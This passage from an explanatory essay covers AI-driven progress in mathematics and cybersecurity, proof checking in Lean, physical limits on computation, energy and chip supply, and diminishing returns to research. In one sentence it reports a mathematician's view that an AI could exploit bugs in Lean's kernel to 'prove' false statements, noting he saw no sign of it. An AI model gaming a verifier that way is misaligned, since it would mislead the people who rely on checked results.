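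DeBardeleben counted 192 record replacements in this table from the start of 2026 to 7 October, across 80 of its 126 entries. The data for earlier years are incomplete, and DeBardeleben does not claim that AI caused the increase. The count overstates how much lasting knowledge the year produced, because the changed entries averaged 2.4 replacements each and many of the new records were soon beaten.

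### The unsolved remainder

OpenAI's model made progress on 9% of the problems it received. Leech and colleagues report that 63% of the 372 results are full solutions, so the model fully solved about 6% of the problems posed. Another 27% of the results solve special cases.

Counting the failures also raises the computing time per published result. If each of the 4,000 problems used three hours of computing, the total would be 12,000 hours, or 32 hours per published result, which is still very little by human standards. The true figure could be higher or lower, because OpenAI's average covers only the problems that produced results.

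AI may still be able to solve the other 91% of the problems. A model that fails to solve a problem in a few hours may succeed with more time, and a better model may arrive within weeks. The Riemann hypothesis went from partly to fully solved within weeks. But the easiest problems were probably solved first, so the next 372 solutions may cost more.

A success rate also depends on who chose the problems. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI reported a 45% rate in an earlier announcement. When the company published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* in August, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that it had not disclosed how many problems it had tried and failed to solve.

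Lists of open problems include only questions that someone could state precisely. Many early successes came from questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Quanta Magazine describes one of the best known, the unit distance problem, as simple to explain and mathematically deep. Much of what mathematicians value is the earlier work that makes a precise question possible, such as inventing a definition, and counting solved problems leaves this work out.

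Secrecy could bias the count in the other direction, because published results would leave out any AI discoveries that companies withhold. Basu and Sabin quote Aaronson as "virtually certain" that AI companies are holding back important discoveries about encryption.

Work on P versus NP illustrates how a field can produce many correct results without getting closer to its goal. In November a design-tool company set AI agents to work on the problem in public. Maier (2026) reports in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* that after about twenty hours, 117 agents had produced 457 lemmas (small intermediate results) that passed Lean's checks. Maier sees no sign in these numbers that an answer is nearer. Earlier theorems show that three broad families of techniques can't settle the question, so even a large number of lemmas that rely on those techniques would be of very little use.

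### Discovery rates in three fields

To judge whether AI has sped up discovery overall, researchers need to compare totals over many years. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, tried this in August in *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026). It plotted public records of discoveries and looked for a change of slope around January 2026. The clearest change was in cybersecurity, where the records count newly disclosed vulnerabilities, flaws that attackers could exploit.

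| Software | Vulnerabilities in 2025 | In 2026, up to the date given | Annual rate compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 (24 June) | 8 times |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 (5 August) | 11 times |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 (4 August) | 2.8 times |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 (11 August) | 2.5 times |

In the first half of 2026, disclosed vulnerabilities rose by 45% from the previous six months, but those that attackers were known to have exploited rose by only 10%. Attackers may need more time, since exploitation can follow disclosure by months or years. The increase in disclosures was also generally smaller for more severe flaws. AI was credited with 15 of the 36 flaws in cURL, a program for transferring data, and 12 of those 15 were of low severity, compared with 10 of the other 21. AI was credited with only 26 of Microsoft's 1,927 flaws. Many discoverers may not mention their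 tools, or people may be looking harder because they fear attackers equipped with AI.

METR found that progress in mathematics had probably accelerated, but the change was hard to measure. New papers in combinatorics roughly doubled, from 377 in January to 743 in July, but a paper isn't necessarily a discovery. AI had helped to solve three problems from several well-known lists of open problems. On one of those lists, by the mathematician Ben Green, just under two problems a year were solved previously.

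METR tracked seven long-running records of algorithmic progress and found no clear acceleration. One was the strength of the chess program Stockfish on fixed hardware, which has risen by about 50 rating points a year since 2013. AI systems had contributed to two others, both for training small neural networks quickly, but the pace of improvement had not clearly changed in either.

Part of this picture was out of date within months. Six improvements after 2010 had lowered one of the seven records, the matrix-multiplication exponent, by 0.0024, to 2.371339. OpenAI's October result lowered it by 0.12, about 50 times as much. In August, METR also listed the Riemann hypothesis as open.

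METR suggests several reasons why the fields differ: people spend more on some searches, some problems suit language models better, companies keep certain discoveries secret, and some records are more complete than others. Another possible reason comes from query complexity. A large program may contain hundreds of undiscovered flaws, and finding any one of them counts, so M in the formula N/(M + 1) is large. A new chess engine counts as an advance only if it beats everything people have already tried, and each record leaves fewer candidates that would beat it. Once a record reaches its best possible value, as the matrix exponent now has, further search cannot improve it. Progress on such records can therefore be slow even when AI searches very well.

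### What proof checking leaves to be done

A search for proofs is only useful if someone can tell which proofs are valid. A proof that convinces its author may contain a subtle error, and an expert may need months to find it. The proof assistant Lean can replace much of this checking. A mathematician or an AI writes each step in a formal language, and a small core program, the kernel, accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps.

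Of OpenAI's 372 October results, 42% came with a complete proof in Lean. Within days the company had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. According to Aaronson, by 20 November no AI result with a Lean proof had needed retracting, while several without one had been retracted. Lean's kernel, which checks the proofs, could still contain errors, and past bugs have allowed proofs that 0 = 1. Aaronson thinks an AI trying to prove something false could almost certainly exploit such errors today, although he saw no sign of this happening.

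#### Stating the problem

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. For example, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0 in Lean. The harmless-looking claim that n − 1 is less than n for every natural number n is therefore false there, because 0 − 1 equals 0. In a long list of definitions, a slip like this could turn a famous conjecture into a trivial statement.

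Someone who understands the field therefore has to read the formal statement, which is usually far less work than reading the proof. The October result on prime numbers runs to 199 pages, but its statement in Lean has nine lines and uses a standard definition. Szeider checked the Lean statement of OpenAI's 3-SAT result and found that it correctly expresses a bound that is weaker than the paper's but still strong enough to refute the hypothesis.

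#### Choosing the problem

When a proof costs a few hundred dollars, a mathematician can afford to try to answer many more questions, and choosing good questions matters more. A machine can generate correct theorems without limit, such as the sums of ever larger numbers, but nearly all of them are worthless.

AI may also help with choosing. But DeBardeleben describes an experiment in which a system for generating hypotheses ran for up to 2,000 rounds. After a few hundred, its new concepts no longer took it further from its starting point, although it kept finding new connections between existing concepts. Without a fresh starting point or a test against reality, such a system can run for a long time without exploring anything very new.

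#### Absorbing the answer

Lean can check a proof that nobody understands. Reading the 17.4 million lines of the Riemann hypothesis proof at one line a second, eight hours a day, would take about 600 working days. Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to reconstruct the proof's ideas in a form that satisfies them. The website that hosts Anthropic's 3-SAT paper labels each paper by how much of it people understand, and labels this one "some parts".

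Even experts may struggle. Another of the October results proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many problems are hard to solve even approximately. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for many years, said the proof felt like "something written by someone who's on psychedelics" (Aaronson 2026, *The Mathocalypse*). The proof mentioned earlier work without explaining why that work applied.

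Other proofs have been much easier to learn from. Mathematicians quickly reduced the proof about Landau–Siegel zeros to five pages. A specialist can also learn something within a day from a surprising use of a familiar idea. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer recognised one of his own techniques in the solutions to two October problems that he thought "could not be farther apart".

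Institutions will take time to adjust to AI. The Straits Times' *'Breathtaking', 'devastating'* (2026) reports concerns that AI could threaten peer review and the value of graduate study. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but its rules predate AI, and in early December it had not decided who, if anyone, should receive the money.

DeBardeleben argues that mathematics is increasingly limited by the work of reviewing, correcting and absorbing results. This is surely true of human understanding, since people can't read proofs much faster than they used to, but machines may not have to wait for them. Four other papers in the October release cite its result on prime numbers, and the proof about equations in fractions relies on two further results from the same release. The model was therefore building on its own theorems before any mathematician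 had absorbed them.

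## Energy and computing power

Even a proof that takes a few hours of computing requires electricity and chips. With heavy automation, the amount of reasoning the world can do depends on how many chips exist, how much power they get and how much computing they do per joule. Physics sets hard limits on computing per joule, and current chips are far from those limits.

### Landauer's bound

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, worked out the least energy a computer needs to erase a bit. *The Thermodynamic Complexity of Circuits* (Condon, Doty and colleagues, 2026) illustrates erasure with a single gas particle in a cylinder. The bit is 1 if the particle is in the top half and 0 if it is in the bottom half. A piston that pushes the particle into the bottom half sets the bit to 0, whatever it was before.

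A gas of one particle has a pressure of kT/V, where T is the temperature, V is the volume and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. Slowly halving the volume at a constant temperature therefore takes

W = ∫ (kT/V) dV = kT × ln(V / ½V) = kT ln 2

of work, all of which leaves the cylinder as heat. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

No device can erase a bit without releasing a minimum amount of heat. Lloyd explains why in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*. The basic laws of physics never turn two different states into the same state, so the information in an erased bit has to go somewhere. If it goes into another bit, the computer has only moved it. If it goes into the random motion of molecules, their entropy rises by at least k ln 2, which at temperature T means at least kT ln 2 of heat.

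The bound applies to a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A bit that is 1 only 10% of the time has 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so erasing it could take less than half as much energy, but only with a device designed for that bias.

The bound also assumes that the erasure is very slow. *A friendly guide to exorcising Maxwell's demon* (2025) explains that a faster erasure needs extra energy, in inverse proportion to the time it takes. *Experimentally achieving minimal dissipation via thermodynamically optimal transport* (2025) reports an experiment that reached this higher minimum to within the measurement error. In one model of a bit that the guide describes, the extra energy would add less than 0.1% at room temperature and the clock speed of current chips.

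Cooling the computer does not reduce the minimum total energy per bit, even though the bound is proportional to temperature. A refrigerator that removes heat at temperature T and releases it into a room at temperature T₀ must release at least T₀/T times as much heat as it removes, so the total is still at least kT₀ ln 2 per bit.

### Limits on the speed of operations

Landauer's bound concerns the energy that a computer turns into heat. Another limit depends on the energy the computer contains, which it can keep. Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved that a quantum system needs a time of at least

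t = h / 4E

to change into a state that a measurement can perfectly distinguish from the original one. Here h is Planck's constant and E is the system's average energy above its lowest possible energy.

The proof is short. A quantum state is a combination of states with definite energies Eₙ, with weights pₙ that add up to 1. The overlap between the original state and the state at time t is

S = Σ pₙ e^(−2πi Eₙt/h)

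For every x ≥ 0, cos x is at least 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x). Applying this to each term gives

Re S ≥ 1 − 4Et/h + (2/π) Im S

Two states are perfectly distinguishable when S = 0. The real and imaginary parts of S are then both zero, which leaves 0 ≥ 1 − 4Et/h, so t is at least h/(4E).

A system that passes through a long sequence of distinguishable states needs twice as long for each change as one that alternates between two states. One joule therefore allows at most about 3 × 10³³ changes per second, whether it powers one fast processor or many slow ones.

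Hans-Joachim Bremermann proposed a similar limit in 1962, counting all of a computer's mass as energy. Bremermann's limit is mc²/h, or about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second for one kilogram. Lloyd uses h/4E for the time per operation and gets a figure four times as high, 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. In real computers, nearly all of this energy stays in the mass of the particles and does no computing. Lloyd mentions criticism that Bremermann misinterpreted the uncertainty principle.

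These figures assume that every operation takes the computer to a new distinguishable state, but this isn't true of every computer. *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* (Jordan, 2017) describes a quantum computer that is in a broad superposition of many stages of the calculation at once, so each operation changes its overall state only slightly. It can run any number of operations while passing through about three distinguishable states. The Margolus-Levitin theorem still holds, but it doesn't limit the number of operations. Jordan concludes that a limit on computing speed requires further assumptions, such as limits on how densely a computer can store information and how fast signals can travel.

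The speed of light limits how quickly chips can exchange data. An AI chip with a clock frequency of 1.83 gigahertz completes a cycle in about half a nanosecond, during which light travels 16 centimetres. Light takes 3.3 microseconds, or about 6,000 cycles, to cross a data centre one kilometre wide. If each step of a calculation needed the previous result from the far side of the building, the chips would be idle almost all the time. They can avoid this only by working mostly on nearby data.

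### Reversible computing

Landauer's bound is a hard limit on erasing, but a computer that never erased anything would avoid it. Each operation would have to be reversible, meaning that its output determines its input. NOT is reversible because it only swaps 0 and 1, but AND is not, because three different pairs of inputs give the output 0.

A gate with three inputs and three outputs can replace AND. It leaves the first two bits unchanged and flips the third if both are 1. If the third bit starts as 0, it ends as the AND of the other two. But the unwanted outputs accumulate, and erasing them would use the energy the gate was meant to save.

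In 1973 Charles Bennett, also at IBM, found a way to remove the intermediate results. The computer finishes its calculation, copies the answer into blank memory, and then runs every step backwards, which leaves the rest of the memory blank again. This roughly doubles the number of steps, and the computer needs enough memory to record the whole calculation.

With less memory, the computer can save only a few checkpoints (copies of its complete state) and must often recompute the others. *Energy-optimal scheduling for clocked reversible computing* (Thumann and Soloveichik, 2026) explains that room for one more checkpoint doubles the longest calculation that can finish without erasing anything, but nearly triples the number of steps. With room for 11 checkpoints, the longest calculation has 1,024 segments, and Bennett's checkpoint method needs 3¹⁰ = 59,049 steps to complete it. That is about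 58 times as many as an ordinary computer needs, though better schedules need somewhat fewer.

Reversible steps also use some energy unless they are infinitely slow, so erasing a checkpoint can use less energy than removing it reversibly. Suppose a reversible step uses one unit of energy, an erasure uses eight, and the memory has room for four checkpoints. Computing each segment and then erasing the old checkpoint uses 1 + 8 = 9 units per segment. The best schedule for a long calculation takes nine reversible steps to advance four segments and then erases one checkpoint, which uses 9 + 8 = 17 units, or 4.25 per segment. If an erasure uses less energy than a reversible step, the best schedule is to erase every old checkpoint.

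Engineers have built reversible devices, but Condon and colleagues say the devices are not ready for widespread use. One approach, adiabatic logic, moves electric charge gradually and recovers most of its energy. *RENESIS* (2026) points out that when an adiabatic gate erases information, it loses about as much energy as ordinary switching takes, far more than Landauer's minimum of kT ln 2. Herr (2025), in *Landauer-Limited Dissipation in Quantum-Flux-Parametron Logic*, describes a superconducting design that would lose only about seven times that minimum on the chip. But superconducting chips need refrigeration, and real refrigerators use much more energy than ideal ones.

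### How far chips are from the limit

At room temperature, one gigawatt pays for

10⁹ / (2.9 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁹

erasures a second. To compare this with a chip, one has to decide how many erasures an arithmetic operation needs.

Nvidia's H100, an AI chip released in 2022, does about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers and uses 700 watts. A gigawatt of H100s would do 1.4 × 10²¹ operations a second, ignoring the power for cooling and other equipment. Newer chips are more efficient, but not by enough to matter for this comparison.

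Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimate that a 4-bit operation takes between 30 and 3,000 transistor switches on a highly efficient chip. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 300. Multiplying numbers with four times as many bits takes about 16 times as many switches, or 4,800 for a 16-bit operation. If each switch erases one bit, a gigawatt at Landauer's bound would power about 7 × 10²⁵ such operations a second, 50,000 times as many as the H100s perform.

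In ordinary chips every switch counts as an erasure, but the arithmetic itself requires far fewer erasures. An operation that turns two 16-bit numbers into one 16-bit result, and keeps only the result, has to erase about 16 bits. If only those bits are counted, the gap is a factor of about 15 million.

Present chip technology will probably stop improving well before it reaches either figure. Ho and colleagues estimate its limit at 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, about 200 times the H100's efficiency after adjusting for precision. Reliable transistors need perhaps 10 to 350 times Landauer's minimum energy for each switch, because random thermal motion would otherwise flip them. The chip also uses energy to charge the wires between transistors.

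| Technology | 16-bit operations per second from one gigawatt | Compared with the H100 |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 1 |
| Estimated limit of present chip technology | 2.9 × 10²³ | 200 |
| Landauer's bound, 4,800 erasures per operation | 7 × 10²⁵ | 50,000 |
| Landauer's bound, 16 erasures per operation | 2 × 10²⁸ | 15 million |

The estimate of 200 is uncertain by a factor of about five in either direction. It also excludes reversible logic, optical connections and chips that compute inside their memory. The last two could matter a lot because moving data uses so much energy. Reading one bit from a separate memory chip takes about 5 × 10⁻¹² joules, nearly 2 billion times Landauer's minimum.

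The energy efficiency of graphics processors, the type of chip most used for AI, has doubled about every 2.7 years. At that rate, a 200-fold improvement would take about 21 years, so this limit would matter in the early 2040s.

### The energy cost of experimental information

Reversible computing can't eliminate all data erasure from research. A computer can undo its own calculations, but experimental results come from outside it, and the laboratory must eventually erase them to make room for new ones.

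Rao (2025), in *Information Efficiency of Scientific Automation*, uses this to limit how much an automated laboratory can learn from a given amount of energy. In each round, the laboratory measures something, updates its beliefs and erases the measurement from its working memory. If a round yields I bits of information about the question, Rao's formula requires at least I × kT ln 2 of work for the measurement. Erasing a result with H(Y) bits of uncertainty requires another H(Y) × kT ln 2. With a total energy budget W,

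information gained ≤ the smaller of H and W / (kT ln 2) − ΣH(Y)

where H is the initial uncertainty about the answer and the sum runs over all rounds. If W is small, energy limits what the laboratory can learn. If W is large, the laboratory learns everything there is to learn about the question, and more energy is of no use.

The chemist needs ten tests to find the one working compound among 1,024. Each test yields one bit and has a result with one bit of uncertainty, so the search requires at least 20 × kT ln 2 of energy, or about 6 × 10⁻²⁰ joules. At that minimum, a kilowatt-hour would be enough for 6 × 10²⁵ searches. If each test is wrong 10% of the time, it yields only 0.53 bits, but erasing the result takes as much energy as before. The minimum energy per bit learned then rises from 2 to 2.9 times kT ln 2.

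Even these tiny figures may be too high. Copying a result into blank memory is reversible, so in principle it can require no energy. An ideal laboratory might therefore need energy only for the erasure, which would halve the minimum in the example without errors. Rao assumes that measuring leaves the free energy of the working memory (the energy available for work) unchanged, but filling a blank memory with random results lowers it.

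The model also leaves out nearly all the resources that experiments use. It excludes the energy needed to grow cells, heat a furnace, make reagents or move a robot arm, the computing needed to choose the next experiment, and the resources needed to maintain the permanent archive of results. It counts rounds rather than hours, so it can't be used to estimate how fast a laboratory could learn.

Rao also compares one general laboratory with a group of specialised ones. In simulations where all of them have the same overhead, the general laboratory is always at least as efficient as the specialised ones. When the energy budget is large, this is mostly because the general laboratory starts with more uncertainty to remove, and the efficiency measure rises with the number of bits removed. The specialised laboratories can be more efficient if they have lower overheads, but Rao chose those overheads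 for illustration.

### Chips, power and grid connections

The largest AI data centre uses roughly a gigawatt. In September the research group Epoch AI put Colossus 2 first in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, with an estimated 946 megawatts for its computing equipment.

The supply of computing power is growing fast, though more slowly than in 2023. Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. The capacity to run AI agents has grown faster, largely because newer chips are better suited to it. Across all chips sold to date, this capacity rose 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, according to Epoch AI's *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (2026). Epoch AI expects that pace to slow.

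Electricity use is growing more slowly. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, an average of 55 gigawatts, and projected 950 terawatt-hours for 2030, according to figures cited by Condon and colleagues. In November the agency raised its projection to 1,000 terawatt-hours under governments' stated policies, as Asianet Newsable reported in *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). AI facilities account for about three quarters of the increase.

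The projection probably implies slower growth in AI computing. If AI used 100 of the 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 and took three quarters of the projected increase, its electricity use would grow 37% a year, to about 490 terawatt-hours by 2030. If chips also became 29% more efficient each year, in line with the 2.7-year doubling time, AI's computing power would grow about 1.8-fold a year rather than 2.5-fold. Larger efficiency gains, for example from less precise arithmetic, would narrow the difference.

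The agency says that delays in connecting data centres to the grid and shortages of memory, chip packaging and power equipment are holding back growth. Packaging joins a processor to the memory chips beside it. A working data centre needs processors, memory, packaging and electricity, so whichever is scarcest limits growth. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can now support, and some will never be built.

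These limits are all economic, institutional or engineering constraints that money and effort can relax. But factories and power lines take years to build, so limits on how fast computing can grow matter long before limits on its total amount. At constant power, computing could grow 50,000-fold before improvements on the H100 reached the Landauer figure based on 4,800 erasures per operation. That would take 12 years if computing grew 2.5-fold a year and 18 years if it grew 1.8-fold. After only four years, researchers would have 39 times as much computing at the faster rate and about 10 times as much at the slower one, both far below what is physically possible.

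Machines that do research could speed up growth by helping to design better chips or plan a grid. They still could not use chips from the first new factory until it was built.

### The minimum duration of a training run

Adding chips can't speed up every calculation. Training an AI model involves processing text in batches and adjusting the model's weights after each batch to predict that text better. Each adjustment can begin only after the previous one is finished. Within each step, the calculation also has to pass through the model's layers one at a time, first forward and then backward.

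Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, calculate how long this must take with an unlimited number of chips. They assume that each layer needs two matrix multiplications in each direction. Starting a multiplication and sending the result to other chips takes at least 9 microseconds in total, so one step through a model with 100 layers takes at least

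4 × 100 × 9 microseconds = 3.6 milliseconds

The number of steps is the number of training tokens divided by the batch size. A common rule is to use about 20 training tokens per weight, and the calculation assumes batches of 4 million tokens.

| Weights in the model | Tokens of text | Steps | Minimum duration | Total operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 5 million | 5 hours | 1.2 × 10²⁶ |
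| 20 trillion | 400 trillion | 100 million | 4 days | 5 × 10²⁸ |
| 430 trillion | 8,600 trillion | 2.2 billion | 90 days | 2 × 10³¹ |

The limit hardly matters for a model of the first size, because developers don't have enough chips to train it in five hours. But the minimum duration grows in proportion to model size. The model in the last row is the largest that a developer could train within three months, no matter how many chips they bought.

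Efficiency falls well before the final limit, because each chip spends more time waiting for data as developers divide the work among more chips. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that for H100s with ordinary connections between groups of eight, this decline starts at around 2 × 10²⁸ operations for a three-month run. Faster connections would delay it to about 10³⁰. In 2024 the largest run had used about 10²⁶ operations, and training runs were growing 4.2-fold a year. At that rate, runs would reach 10²⁸ in about three years and the final limit in about seven or eight.

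The supply of text might become a problem sooner. At 20 tokens per weight, the estimated stock of 300 trillion tokens of human text is enough to train a model with 15 trillion weights. Larger models would need repeated or synthetic text.

Larger batches would shorten training by reducing the number of steps, but only up to a point. Each batch gives an estimate of how to change the weights, and averaging over more text makes the estimate more precise. Once it is precise enough, enlarging the batch hardly reduces the number of steps. Better models can use larger batches because their remaining errors are smaller and take more text to detect, but researchers disagree about how quickly the useful batch size grows. Wider models with fewer layers would also save time if they learned as well as deeper ones.

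Faster hardware can help too. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think technology similar to today's could cut the delay from 9 microseconds to about 0.9 at best. This would raise the three-month limit 100-fold, because the total number of operations grows with the square of the model's size. Light travels only 270 metres in 0.9 microseconds, so chips at opposite ends of a large data centre could not exchange results that quickly.

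The three-month limit therefore depends partly on physics and partly on how training works today. Developers can test new ideas by running many smaller experiments at once, but if the design of one large model depends on results from the last, their minimum training times add up. If batch sizes turned out to grow much faster than the number of layers, the limit could rise to 3 × 10³⁶ operations, but a run of that size would take more energy than the world uses in a year.

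## Diminishing returns to research

More chips would let machines do more reasoning, but each additional unit of reasoning may produce less progress than the last. In many fields, each researcher already produces less progress than one did fifty years ago. No known law of nature or theorem determines how fast returns diminish, so economists estimate the rate from historical records.

### Research productivity

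Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured the decline in research productivity in several industries and in the US economy as a whole. They define research productivity as the rate of progress divided by research effort. Progress is usually a percentage growth rate, such as that of the number of transistors on a chip. Effort is research spending divided by the wage of a skilled worker, which gives the number of researchers the money could hire.

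Engineers have doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years since the early 1970s, a trend known as Moore's law. By 2014, keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as much research effort as it had in the early 1970s, so research productivity had fallen by the same factor.

Bloom and colleagues found similar declines in farming and medicine. From 1969 to 2009, yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat grew by 1 to 2% a year, while the research effort to improve seeds rose severalfold, and more than twentyfold for corn and soybeans on the narrowest measure. Drug research effort rose ninefold between 1970 and 2014, but the number of new drugs approved each year less than doubled, so research productivity fell fivefold. It had been down elevenfold in 2007, before approvals recovered. In cancer research, the years of life saved per 100,000 people for each published clinical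 trial fell from more than eight in 1985 to just over one in 2006.

Across the whole US economy, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s and research productivity has fallen 41-fold, halving about every 13 years. Ritter (2026) reports in *What Does It Mean for Science to Slow Down?* that output per person grew by an average of 2.5% a year from 1948 to 1973, 2% from 1974 to 1999 and 1.4% since 2000, although the number of researchers has more than doubled since the early 1970s.

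The pattern also appears outside the United States. Nintil, a blog on science and technology, mentions a 2020 study by Boeing and Hünermund that applied the same method to other countries. *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, from What's New Under the Sun, also finds that improvements in various fields require more and more effort.

Research can still be a good investment. Ritter cites a Congressional Budget Office estimate that each dollar of federal spending on non-defence research adds $2 to $5 to the economy over three decades.

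### A model of research effort

Economists often describe diminishing returns with the formula

growth rate of A = c × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is the level of knowledge or technology, S is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ describes how much is lost when more people work at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate. If λ is 0.5, doubling the effort raises the growth rate by only 41%, perhaps because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β describes how much harder progress becomes as A rises.

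Steady growth requires S^λ to rise as fast as A^β. The ratio r = λ/β is then the number of times A doubles for each doubling of effort. For Moore's law, effort rose 18-fold (4.2 doublings) over about 43 years, while the number of transistors doubled 21 or 22 times, so r was about 5. For the whole economy, Bloom and colleagues' estimates imply an r of about a third.

Suppose r is a third, with λ = 1 and β = 3. If research effort grows by 4.5% a year, technology improves by 1.5% a year. Now suppose machines suddenly make research effort ten times as large, and it then keeps growing by 4.5% a year.

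| Years after the jump | Growth rate of technology | Total progress, in years at the old rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15% | 0 |
| 1 | 10.7% | 8 |
| 5 | 5.3% | 28 |
| 10 | 3.5% | 42 |
| 20 | 2.4% | 61 |
| 50 | 1.7% | 99 |

A tenfold increase in research effort raises the growth rate of technology tenfold at first, but growth then falls back towards 1.5% because the extra progress makes further progress harder. Technology ends up permanently ahead of where it would have been by a factor of 10^r, or about 2.2. This is a lead of 51 years, the time research effort would have taken to grow tenfold anyway.

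Even so, the temporary gain can be large. With a hundredfold jump in effort, the same formula gives 90 years of progress in the first decade. If λ is 0.5 and r is still a third, it gives 56 years. Diminishing returns of this size are therefore compatible with Amodei's forecast of 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, if research needs only thinking.

The outcome changes if progress itself increases research effort. Suppose that S is proportional to A, as it might be if better AI software meant proportionally more AI researchers. The formula becomes

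growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ−β)

Growth slows down as A rises if r is less than 1 (β is larger than λ), stays steady if r is exactly 1, and accelerates if r is greater than 1. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.3, for example, each doubling takes 19% less time than the one before. If the first takes a year, the formula predicts infinitely many doublings within 5.3 years. No real process can do that, so the formula must stop applying at some point.

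Falling research productivity therefore doesn't rule out acceleration. Chips are the best-known example of falling productivity, yet they have an r of about 5. Progress accelerates when it increases research effort faster than it makes further progress harder.

### Easy ideas and the burden of knowledge

Progress could be getting harder because researchers have already found the easy ideas. After physicists discovered the electron, finding the remaining particles required much larger equipment. On this view, the difficulty lies in the subject itself and would be the same for any researcher, human or machine.

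The economist Benjamin Jones developed another explanation, the burden of knowledge. As knowledge accumulates, researchers need longer to learn what others have found, which leaves them fewer years to find anything new. They can learn less by specialising, but then they need larger teams to combine what they know. The remaining ideas might be no harder to find than the old ones for someone who had already learned everything relevant.

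AI would relieve the burden of knowledge much more directly than the shortage of easy ideas, because developers can train a model once on the literature of many fields and then run thousands of copies. AI can also help find easy ideas that people overlooked, such as the link between fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome, but those would run out too.

In the model, a burden that grows with A is part of β. If it accounted for half of β in the whole economy, removing it would raise r from a third to two thirds. This would be a lasting improvement rather than a one-time jump, but r would still be below 1.

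Longer training alone probably accounts for much less than half. Someone who retires at 65 has 40 years for independent research if they start at 25 and 33 years if they start at 32, a loss of 18%. Ritter points out that the number of researchers has grown a great deal, even after a discount for longer training. The losses from specialisation and large teams are harder to measure and could be larger.

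Researchers may also have become less able on average, presumably because a country that trains many more scientists has to choose them less selectively. Ekerdt and Wu, whose study Noah Smith (2026) cites in *A golden age of science is coming*, estimate that this has lowered average ability in American research by 37 to 53%. They consider it a substantial part of the fall in research productivity, but a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 leaves much of the decline that Bloom and colleagues found unexplained. AI would also remove this cause, because a copy of a model is as able as the original.

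Some of the decline in returns may come from institutions, an explanation the White House science office appears to favour, according to Ritter. *科学"大减速* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网, reports that the median age at which American researchers receive their first major grant is 42, up from 35 in the 1980s. That delay could reflect longer training, but it could equally reflect funders' preference for established scientists, which more intelligent machines would not change.

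### Disputes over the decline

#### Percentages and absolute gains

Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions why constant percentage growth should be the benchmark. If a team of constant size raises a field's yield by two bushels every year, the percentage increase shrinks as the yield rises, although the team is just as productive in bushels.

The number of transistors on a chip rose about 3 million-fold in 43 years. Over that period, chip research productivity fell when measured by percentage growth in that number, but rose more than 100,000-fold when measured by transistors added.

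Whether progress is measured in percentages or absolute amounts matters much less for crops and drugs. A crop yield that grows by 1.5% a year rises only 1.8-fold in 40 years, and so does the number of bushels added each year. If research effort rose twentyfold over that time, productivity measured in bushels still fell elevenfold. The drug figures are already counts of approved drugs, and they show a fivefold fall.

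The value of r also depends on how technology is measured. If someone measured it by the square of the number of transistors, r would double even though the research was the same. To use an r above 1 as the test of whether a feedback loop accelerates, researchers have to measure progress by the amount of research effort it adds.

#### Ideas and growth

Economic growth is an indirect measure of discovery, because companies also have to turn ideas into something people buy. Asterisk magazine has suggested that ideas might have become harder to sell, rather than harder to find.

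Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, tested whether ideas are getting harder to find, using 45 years of patent records covering all US firms. The number of patents per unit of research spending increased. Firms whose patenting grew faster also had faster growth in output per worker, and this relationship stayed fairly steady. However, the average firm's growth after accounting for its patents declined.

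Patents may be a poor measure of the number of new ideas, since firms might divide one invention among several patents or patent trivial improvements to deter lawsuits. An earlier version of the study by Fort and colleagues found little evidence of a long-term decline in high-quality patents, which partly answers this objection. But a patent that is high-quality by the standards of its time may not represent the same amount of progress as one from 1980.

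The patent evidence is a stronger objection to Bloom and colleagues' figure for the whole economy than to their case studies. Transistor counts and crop yields measure technology directly, and in both cases research effort rose far more than the rate of progress. If Fort and colleagues are right about the economy, faster discovery through AI might raise living standards less than expected, even if ideas get no harder to find.

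#### Disruptive papers and patents

Others have looked for a slowdown in citations. The CD index measures whether a paper displaces the work it builds on or adds to it. It looks at later papers that cite the original paper, the earlier work in its reference list, or both:

CD = (papers citing only the original − papers citing both) / all of these papers

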